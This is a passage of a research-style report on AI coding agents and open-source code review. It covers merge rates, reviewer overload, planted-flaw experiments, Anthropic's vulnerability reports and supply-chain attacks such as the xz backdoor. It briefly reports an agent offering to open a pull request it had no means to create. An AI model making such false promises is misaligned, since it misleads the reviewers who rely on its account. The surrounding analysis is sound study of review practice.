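Merge rates generally varied more by type of task than by agent. Maintainers merged 82.1% of changes to documentation, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of attempts to make code run faster. Bug fixes were an exception, with 83.0% merged for Codex and only 45.6% for Devin. The agents did different tasks in different projects, so the table does not rank their abilities. Devin's record also begins about five months before those of Codex and Copilot, and its merge rate rose from about 60% to 80% over the period.

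*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that the merge rate for human pull requests was about 85% throughout the study period, while agents reached 68.2% in their best period. Many rejections have causes other than poor quality, so merge rates do not directly measure how good the agents' work is.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests by hand. In 35.7% of them, tests failed or a reviewer said that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, for example because they duplicated other work, had been left inactive or were only someone's trial of the tool. The researchers found no visible reason for the remaining 33.1%. The agents' code could therefore be at fault in anywhere from about one third to about two thirds of the rejections, depending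 on how many of the unexplained ones involved bad code.

A merge does not prove quality either. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests and found that in 79.1% nobody had asked for a revision or added a correction. The code may have needed none, or the reviewer may have approved it after a glance. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was a poor indicator of the quality of the resulting code.

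*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. This is consistent with a queue model's prediction that more work goes through unchecked when a project exceeds its review capacity. It could also reflect repositories where one person works alone with an agent. There may be nobody else to review the code in those repositories, and that person may have read it before opening the pull request.

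The figure is also out of date. AIDev ends on 1 August 2025, only a few months after several of the agents first appear in it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used the full histories of another collection of repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-authored pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen almost to the rate for human work, about 14%.

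Agarwal and colleagues consider this unsettled. They cite another study in which individual reviewers became less careful over time, approving more and commenting less. Their result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

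### GitHub's totals for 2026

AIDev now covers a tiny share of the pull requests that agents open. Agents opened 110 million in September 2026 alone, according to GitHub data reported by Rojas (2026). At that rate, they take about six hours to open as many as AIDev contains, although GitHub's figure also covers private repositories.

Agents started 17% of all pull requests in March and more than 40% by September. Merged pull requests reached 1.3 billion in the year to 30 September, up from 402 million two years earlier. Agents' pull requests were also somewhat more likely to change several files (87%, compared with 79% for the others), which usually gives a reviewer more to read.

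GitHub describes its count of agent pull requests as a minimum, because it includes only those from agents it can detect. Judging by the published numbers, the true figure could be a good deal higher. Agents opened about six times as many pull requests in September as in March, so they opened about 18 million of March's total of about 108 million. Pull requests without a detected agent therefore rose from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Either people working without agents became far more productive in those six months, or many people used agents that GitHub did not recognise.

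Like GitHub's earlier figures, these totals include teams' work on their own projects, so they do not show how much reaches volunteer maintainers. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* gives a better indication of work from outsiders. It counts the code and pull requests that people send to public repositories in other countries, and reports a 16% rise from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

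### Why maintainers describe a crisis when the averages barely move

While maintainers wrote of exhaustion and closed their projects to newcomers, the average popular project received fewer than two extra pull requests a week. The researchers who measured this increase disagree about what it means. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* calls the problem an ecosystem-wide crisis. Raskin and colleagues think it is intense in the affected projects but unevenly spread, and may be less severe overall than it seems to the people who deal with it every day.

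Much of the disagreement comes from timing. At least 90% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found date from 2026, after the data on the 294 projects end. GitHub's count of agents' pull requests grew sixfold between March and September 2026. Individual projects report the same timing. Pull requests were not a problem for curl in January 2026 but were by the autumn, when Apache DataFusion's backlog also grew. A small average change in 2025 is therefore largely consistent with maintainers saying in 2026 that they were overwhelmed. Repeating the forecast study with data from 2026 would probably show larger effects, though nobody has published such a study.

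Timing can't explain the complaints from 2025, but some of the best known were about vulnerability reports to curl. Those reports arrived privately, so none of these studies count them. A researcher who looked only at curl's pull requests would have missed the project's worst year for slop.

The burden is also uneven, and combined figures hide this. In the forecast study, the 520 extra pull requests a week could have come from intake doubling at about 20 average projects, with no change at the other 274. Maintainers of those 20 would have good reason to speak of a crisis and would be more likely to write blog posts about it. Kibana's share of the growth and the two repositories with 42% of the labelled slop both suggest this kind of concentration, though the 42% figure may overstate it because it partly reflects which maintainers use labels. The researchers could settle the question by publishing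 the change in each of the 294 projects.

Even a small increase in pull requests could matter to a project already close to its limit. In the simple queue with one reviewer who can check 10 pull requests a week, a 6.8% rise from 8 arrivals a week lengthens the average delay by about a third. The same rise from 9.5 arrivals exceeds the reviewer's capacity, and the backlog grows indefinitely. Reviewers in many projects were struggling before generative AI, so some of those projects may well have been near that point. The study of the 294 projects did not measure how long pull requests waited, so this remains a hypothesis.

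Unlabelled slop is a weaker explanation. It almost certainly accounts for the small total in the study of labels, but the forecast study did not rely on labels. It counted every pull request from an account without a bot marker, so every rejection lowered the merge rate, whether or not the maintainer labelled it as slop. If slop had made up a quarter of all pull requests in 2025, and maintainers had rejected nearly all of it, the merge rate should have fallen by far more than 1% or even 4%. The survey's 25% might be right for 2026, or for the projects whose maintainers chose to answer, but it cannot be right for these 294 projects in 2025.

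Time spent before a quick closure is the hardest explanation to test. The median of six hours between opening and closing includes time when the maintainer was asleep or at work, so the actual effort may have been two minutes or two hours. Half of the slop pull requests received at most one comment from someone other than the author, which suggests that many took little time. At half an hour each, the 454 at transformers would have taken about 227 hours. A team with paid staff could do that work over several months, but one volunteer with three hours a week would need a year and a half.

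The submissions that take more effort to review are probably the ones that nobody calls slop. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot pull request to Aspire, a Microsoft toolkit, that maintainers closed without merging after a long discussion, many revisions and repeated test runs. A merge rate counts it the same as one closed at a glance. They acknowledge that they had no measure of effort, and neither of the two larger studies recorded reviewers' hours.

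## Experiments and company studies: what reviewers catch as volume rises

GitHub's records show whether maintainers merged a change, but not whether they overlooked a mistake in it. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers plant known flaws in code and ask people to review it. Other researchers have followed developers inside companies to see how code review differs when output grows.

### How often reviewers find planted flaws

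In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service. The code contained two common vulnerabilities. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and gave all but the first instructions about security.

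| Instruction | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A simple instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist added a measurable benefit. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. In the three instructed groups, 62% of reviewers found the weak method, about three times the 21% in the first group.

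People in the first group who missed the flaws often said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the code's structure, or knew too little about security. Three considered such flaws someone else's responsibility. An instruction can redirect reviewers' attention without giving them the knowledge they lack, and nearly four in ten of the instructed reviewers still missed the weak method.

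Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the password in the log, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither relationship was clear for the weak method. Reviewers set their own pace, so the result does not prove that slowing down helps, since careful reviewers may take more time anyway.

Reviewers often miss ordinary bugs too. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 people a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One bug denied some customers a discount. Of the 56 people who saw its file first, 34 found it (61%), compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it last (36%). The other bug led to a wrong shipping charge, and its position made a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Of the 106 participants, 30 found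 neither bug and only 26 found both.

About three quarters of the participants said afterwards that the file's position had not affected them. But on average they had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Maintainers who believe they review as carefully as ever could be mistaken in the same way. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), which compares file positions with later bug fixes, also concludes that file order matters for review quality.

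Neither experiment varied the amount of code. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in larger changes, but they used five files because more participants would have abandoned a longer review. This makes large changes, which reviewers complain about most, hard to study experimentally. Repository data show that reviewers are wary of them. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that larger agent-authored pull requests were less likely to be merged, even after controlling for which agent wrote them and whether anyone had reviewed them. This result doesn't show how many bugs reviewers miss in the large changes they accept.

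### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on developers' use of commercial AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what most companies could expect.

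Developers reached the target after ten months. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from cutting the same work into smaller pieces. AI's share of the increase is less certain. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Other methods put the average effect of adoption as low as 14%.

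The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The next table applies the study's approximate percentages to this growth, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
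| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which ones.

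Overall merge times understated the delays in human review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received human comments took more than about 63 hours from the first recorded change to the merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them merged without human comments.

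After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the extra time seems to have gone into discussion or waiting.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. AI reviewers may have caught many of the mistakes that people no longer looked for, and the coding tools improved during the study. The researchers also checked whether people who submitted AI-written pull requests had to send bug fixes soon afterwards. They sent more fixes, but they also sent more new features, and the difference between the two was negligible.

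Reverts rose in number even though they fell as a share of pull requests. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers made an estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI, with 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

Teams revert a change only after someone notices the harm, and only if undoing the change is easier than repairing it. The password in Braz's log file would not make the program fail, so it could stay there for years. *Does Order Matter?* also cites research in which three quarters of the defects found in review concerned how easy the code was to maintain. Code that is hard to maintain usually still works, so nobody has an immediate reason to revert it. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts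 as a main measure partly because teams also undo changes that contain no defect, for example during a redesign.

Even if the company had counted every missed flaw, the percentage of pull requests merged with one might have changed little. Suppose that one pull request in 100 contains a serious flaw, that a review with comments catches half of these flaws, as reviewers did in Fregnan's experiment, and that nothing else catches any. If 39% of pull requests receive such a review, 0.81% of all pull requests are merged with a serious flaw. If only 21% do, 0.90% are. That difference could easily go unnoticed in a revert rate. But the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests, so about 3.4 times as many flaws would get through. Nearly all of that increase comes from volume. The drop in reviews with comments adds little because even those reviews catch only half of the flaws.

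### Reviewers who use AI still struggle to keep up

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied reviewers at their own company, a large multinational software firm. All four researchers worked at Microsoft at the time. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review load, and then sent a survey to a random selection of people who had recently commented on code. They used 2,590 responses, from about 9% of the people invited. Some questions went to only a few hundred respondents.

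More than half of the respondents (56%) said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since developers began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Respondents also compared how often they met particular problems before and after the change:

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
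| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

AI tools write fluent descriptions, which probably explains the improvement in the last row. Reviewers can therefore get a better explanation of a change from an author who understands it less.

AI tools had not solved the problem of volume. About 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and most of them used it at least half the time. The researchers tested four measures of how much people used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review themselves reported slightly more difficulty. Yet 78% of those asked thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster.

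These answers do not contradict each other. Developers with the longest queues have the most reason to turn to AI, and several interviewees said they had started using it for this reason. The comparison is also weak because an AI bot had commented on pull requests that 93% of the respondents reviewed, so even people who never used AI themselves received some of its help. The survey cannot show how much worse the queues would be without AI, but it does show that review had become harder at this company despite widespread AI use.

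More than half of the reviewers who were asked said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Nearly half said they worried at least half the time that they had relied too much on AI and reviewed too little themselves.

One interviewee said reviewers used to spend less time on code from colleagues who usually wrote good code. Now reviewers may not know how much of a change a colleague wrote or even read, so this interviewee reviewed every pull request as carefully as an intern's. If AI makes a regular contributor's record less informative, reviewers lose one of their main ways to save time.

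The interview and survey results differed on some points. Interviewees complained of authors who repeated mistakes or ignored comments, while survey respondents said that both happened less often than before. The researchers suggest that people with heavy review loads may see more of this behaviour. These reviewers give the most vivid accounts, but they may not be typical even within one company.

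### How people and AI tools review AI-written code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-authored pull requests from the AIDev dataset in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review of any kind and another 23% had only AI reviewers, so people visibly took part in reviewing only 16%.

In repositories for which the researchers had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The low overall figure for agents may therefore have more to do with the repositories than with who wrote the code. All of these percentages are too low by an unknown amount, because the researchers counted an approval without comment as no review.

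The content of human reviews differed much more. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were commands to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. A measure of human oversight based on comment counts will include these commands, as well as remarks such as "thanks", which the researchers could not reliably separate from real criticism.

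Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed a person's. The difference is small, about one extra comment in every five conversations, because conversations about human code averaged 1.76 comments. In one of the longer exchanges, an agent offered to create a separate pull request. The reviewer later asked where it was and learned that the agent had no way to create one.

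Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite for whole pull requests, which drew less discussion when agents wrote them than when people did, even per changed line. Both results can be right, because Zhong and colleagues measured how long a conversation lasts once someone starts it, and reviewers may start fewer conversations about agents' code.

Zhong's team also found that developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 suggested by human ones. Each group therefore produced about 14,500 adopted suggestions, but the AI reviewers also produced about 73,000 that nobody adopted, compared with about 11,000 from people. Some of these were probably correct, and developers may have ignored others without reading them. Still, if reading and rejecting each one took a minute, the unadopted AI suggestions would have taken more than 1,200 hours. The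 adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

AI and human reviewers also looked for different things. More than 95% of AI comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement. Human reviewers did this too, but nearly a third of their comments on human-written code asked what a change was for or why the author had made it. Such questions can reveal that a correct change is unnecessary. In 872 of the 928 conversations where an AI tool reviewed AI-written code, the same tool had written the code, so the review was rarely independent.

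In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written code less than human-written code and paid particular attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. But they reported largely the same kinds of checks for both. These findings are based on self-reports rather than observed reviews.

### How far the results apply to volunteers and strangers

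The participants in the planted-flaw experiments had never seen the code. Maintainers usually know their project well, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites evidence that familiarity with the code is among the strongest predictors of how many defects a reviewer finds. Maintainers can also run a suspicious change before deciding. They may therefore do better than the 3% and 21% in Braz's first group. But the participants had only one short change to review and no backlog. The percentages are a poor guide to open-source projects, but the finding that people mostly notice what they are looking for probably applies there too.

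In the company studies, contributors and reviewers are colleagues. An employee who submits a bad change will usually still be there next week to fix it, and managers can require everyone to test their work first. The company with the output target could also buy AI reviewers and ask more developers to review. Volunteer maintainers have little control over strangers, but they are free to reject their work, which company reviewers can rarely do. At the company with the target, the merge rate was still 85% at the end. The same overload in an open-source project might instead lead to long waits and more rejections, at least for outsiders. The project's own members could be affected more like the company's developers, because they can often merge changes with little review and already use agents heavily.

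Of these results, the flat revert rate applies least to small libraries. Paying customers and support staff help a company notice failures, but a small library may have few people watching for them, and a one-time contributor has often left by the time a problem appears.

Company averages also don't show how unevenly open-source projects divide review work. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) measured five projects before AI agents were common. Depending on the project, the average reviewer handled 1.8 to 2.9 reviews a day, while the busiest 5% handled at least five to eight. If volume doubled and the work stayed divided the same way, those people would have at least ten to sixteen a day.

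The studies by Duma and Zhong come closest to volunteers' situation because they cover open-source projects. But the agent-authored pull requests in AIDev often come from insiders, and Zhong and colleagues included only projects where AI tools had reviewed at least 100 pull requests. Neither study looks at strangers' contributions separately or measures how many flaws reviewers missed.

None of the experiments described here varied the reviewer's load. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites research that ranks workload among the strongest influences on review quality. At the company with the target, load doubled while the share of reviews with comments fell, but the tools, the size of changes and the review process changed at the same time. An experiment could isolate the effect of load by giving every participant the same flawed pull request, some after two other reviews and the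 rest after ten, and comparing how many in each group found the flaw.

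## Security incidents and unfixed flaws: how overloaded review weakens the supply chain

A flaw in one open-source project can harm people who have never heard of it, because programs build on components that depend on other components. Engineers call this network the software supply chain. An attacker who gets harmful code into a popular component, or finds an unfixed flaw in it, can reach everyone who builds on it.

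Overloaded review could contribute to such attacks in six ways. In the table, "observed" means that something has happened, "plausible" means that related evidence supports the prediction of harm, and "speculative" means that the prediction rests mainly on reasoning.

| Route to harm | Observed | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports wait behind others | Delays and unanswered reports | Plausible: attackers find the same flaw in the meantime. Speculative: they flood a project on purpose to bury a report. |
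| People find flaws faster than maintainers fix them | A growing stock of unfixed flaws | Plausible: attackers exploit that stock. |
| Reviewers approve harmful changes | A case at one small project | Plausible: overload makes this more common. |
| Attackers build a contribution history | The xz backdoor, without any sign of AI | Plausible: AI agents do the same work cheaply. Speculative: one attacker does it at hundreds of projects. |
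| Exhausted maintainers hand over control or leave | A handover at xz | Plausible: AI submissions drive people away from critical projects. |
| Attackers target automated triage tools | At least one case | Plausible: more cases follow as overloaded projects adopt such tools. |

### Real reports stuck in the queue

Overloaded teams leave reports of real vulnerabilities waiting. In October 2026, curl's security team stopped working through its inbox for a few days because it needed to prepare a release without interruption. According to Stenberg, the team had five more confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with soon after it resumed.

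Reports to other projects have gone unanswered. Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by 2 November 2026. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them, leaving 1,452 (29%) unanswered. Some of the unanswered reports were recent, and some maintainers may have fixed the flaw without replying.

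Other real flaws are delayed before they reach a maintainer. Security firms working for Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but the company had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic and its partners lacked the capacity to report them.

These delays put users at risk if an attacker finds the same flaw before the fix is out. That is plausible because people with the same AI tools often find the same bugs, as the Linux kernel's security team discovered. curl's detailed record includes no confirmed attack of this kind, but attackers rarely reveal when they found a flaw. In theory, an attacker could also send a project convincing false reports to delay its response to a real one, though the surges at curl had simpler explanations, such as one company's scanning schedule.

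### Flaws found faster than maintainers fix them

The best public figures on unfixed flaws come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to powerful models to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also uses these models to scan open-source projects, and had scanned more than 1,000 by May. Its public statistics cover only the open-source scans.

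Anthropic keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry shows little more than a date and a hash, a code computed from the details of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to check that they have not changed. Anthropic keeps the project's name and the type of bug secret until a waiting period ends.

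The most critical analysis of the ledger is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the 7,349 entries as of 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
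| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes than in September and called the result "a staggering failure". But 217 is too low a count of fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, but the ledger marks only 217 of them as "fixed". The other 412 are probably among the 4,866, because 217 and 4,866 add up to almost exactly the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported.

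VulnCheck also compared the fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings. Most of these are unchecked candidates that maintainers have not seen and so could hardly have fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick suggests this may explain the sharp tone.

The larger count of patches still shows a growing gap. Openwall (2026), a security site, quoted the dashboard's figures from May, which allow a comparison:

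| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one still tripled. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because maintainers had only just received many of the reports and will decide not to fix some of the flaws.

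Anthropic finds and reports the flaws, but each project's maintainers have to write and release the fix. Even when a report comes with a patch, a maintainer has to check that it works and breaks nothing else. Projects that use the component then have to adopt the new version. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of security updates proposed by Dependabot, a GitHub bot that alerts projects when a component needs replacing. These updates faced delays and rejections even though the fixes were ready-made.

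The 680 projects had each received an average of seven to eight reports from Anthropic, which is only one of many senders. Some projects receive far more, such as curl, which got 45 findings in a single delivery. In a May update quoted on longform.social, Anthropic said that several maintainers had described themselves as severely short of capacity, and that some had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

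Maintainers seem to have dealt with the most serious flaws first. By Anthropic's estimate in May, they had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, or 14%, compared with 6% of all reported flaws. But sorting by severity works only if the ratings are reliable. KIberblick, citing VulnCheck, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

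### Moving the checking to maintainers

Human review had also become the bottleneck at Anthropic. By October, the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. More projects can now request scans through OSS Scanner and sort the findings themselves.

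This gets information sooner to maintainers who have agreed to receive it, but they then have to separate real flaws from false ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its total of reported flaws fell in November because many turned out to be duplicates of its own findings, so maintainers may have assessed the same flaw more than once.

Anthropic marks a flaw as a "duplicate" when it matches another of Anthropic's own entries, so the sudden rise in duplicates is evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic. VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but the rise is little evidence of whether outsiders, including attackers, had found the same flaws.

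Anthropic's accuracy figure comes from the outside firms, which confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But they counted duplicates and flaws that maintainers would decline to fix, and the figure excludes findings that went to maintainers without an outside check. A finding can also be a real bug without being a security problem, as the curl team ultimately concluded about 36 of its 45 findings.

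Better-prepared reports might be fixed more often. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI scanning project that checks each finding and includes a demonstration the maintainer can reproduce. It had reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which had fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's average, but a far higher share were fixed. However, the publisher supplied these figures itself, and it may have chosen more responsive projects or found bugs easier to fix.

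Companies with paid security teams can also fix more flaws. After joining Glasswing, Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, according to Anthropic, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Volunteer projects cannot expand their teams in the same way. In October, Anthropic opened its models to more defenders, which will probably increase the number of reports. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026), security experts welcomed the faster discovery but said the bottleneck was fixing the flaws.

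Publication deadlines add to the pressure. According to a June analysis by VulnCheck, Anthropic's policy is to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or 45 days after a patch, with extensions and exceptions. Anthropic plans to move to a 30-day period in January 2027 for high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Deadlines discourage maintainers from ignoring flaws, and publication alerts users to flaws attackers may already have found. But if an overloaded team misses the deadline and gets no extension, attackers can read about the flaw before there is a fix.

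### More known flaws and more fixes

Finding more flaws does not by itself make software less safe, since the flaws already existed. Anthropic's findings included a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, that an attacker could have used to forge certificates and pose as a legitimate service (The Hacker News, 2026). Once users install a fix for such a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against them. Anthropic argues that software will be far safer if the industry manages to fix the flaws AI finds.

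Attackers have so far used only a small share of the newly recorded flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, or less than 0.5%.

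These percentages are only partly reassuring. The exploited share held steady at 1.4% while the total more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. Researchers can also count only the attacks they notice, and recent flaws have had less time to be attacked. The low figure for Anthropic's CVEs is weak evidence about the unfixed flaws in its ledger, because most of those are still secret.

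### Harmful changes that reviewers approve

Reviewers might also let new flaws in. In experiments, reviewers often overlooked planted flaws, even when they had only one short change to read. For supply chain security, it matters whether maintainers make such mistakes more often when they are tired or rushed.

Siddiq and colleagues studied how projects handle security work by AI agents. They searched the titles and descriptions of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests for security terms and checked the matches by hand, which left 1,293 security-related pull requests, or about 4%. Agents fixed some vulnerabilities but more often did supporting work, such as adding tests, improving error handling, and changing documentation or configuration.

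Maintainers merged a smaller share of agents' security-related pull requests than of their other pull requests, and took longer to decide on them. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny, but they did not observe the reviewers, so the pull requests may have spent some of the extra time waiting for review. Rejection was more strongly associated with complex changes and wordy descriptions than with explicit security topics.

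These results are mildly reassuring about changes that contributors present as security work. But a dangerous change may look like something else, such as a new feature that happens to expose passwords. Siddiq's search would miss it unless the title or description mentioned security, so the study cannot show how many flaws entered projects through the other 96% of agents' pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues also cite a study of 157 projects, which merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Maintainers accepted similar shares without asking for changes (54.9% and 58.5%), which does not suggest they were much more cautious about agents' code in general.

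At least one attacker unknown to a project's maintainers has got harmful code through review. In June 2025, a new GitHub account sent a pull request to ETHcode, a small tool for developers on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The security company ReversingLabs reported that the pull request, presented as a modernisation of the code, changed about 4,000 lines. Two of those lines added a malicious component. A project member and GitHub's AI reviewer both looked at the pull request before the project merged it.

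The size of the change probably helped hide those two lines. The case is evidence that a stranger can get a harmful change approved, but ReversingLabs did not describe ETHcode as flooded with submissions, so it is not evidence that overload was the cause. A link to overload is still plausible, because an attacker would have an easier time in a project that skipped human reviews under pressure, as the company that doubled its output did.

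### The xz backdoor

The best-documented attack on an exhausted maintainer targeted xz Utils, a set of data compression tools that most Linux systems include, and took more than two years. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for years, mostly alone and without pay. Russ Cox, a software engineer, later reconstructed the attack from public emails and code changes.

Someone using the name Jia Tan created a GitHub account in 2021 and sent xz a first small patch that October. Useful patches followed. In the spring of 2022, other people unknown to the project began complaining on its mailing list that Collin was too slow. One of them, using the name Jigar Kumar, wrote that there would be no progress until xz had a new maintainer.

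Collin replied in June that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. He reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Another unknown correspondent, Dennis Ens, expressed sympathy and then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Many investigators suspect that the people who complained were working with Jia Tan, but nobody has proved it or publicly established who Jia Tan was.

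By early 2023, Jia Tan could merge changes into xz and was publishing releases. Jia Tan also became the project's contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software for crashes. Later that year, Jia Tan had the service switch off a feature that the backdoor later relied on, which made the tests less likely to expose the attack.

In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like damaged archives for testing xz. The script that extracted the code during the build was in the release archive Jia Tan published, but not in the public code repository. Even a careful reviewer of the repository would therefore have seen only unreadable test files.

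The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. OpenSSH does not need xz, but several Linux distributions modified it in a way that also loaded xz's library. On those systems, anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands without a password. Other logins could still work as usual, so most users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

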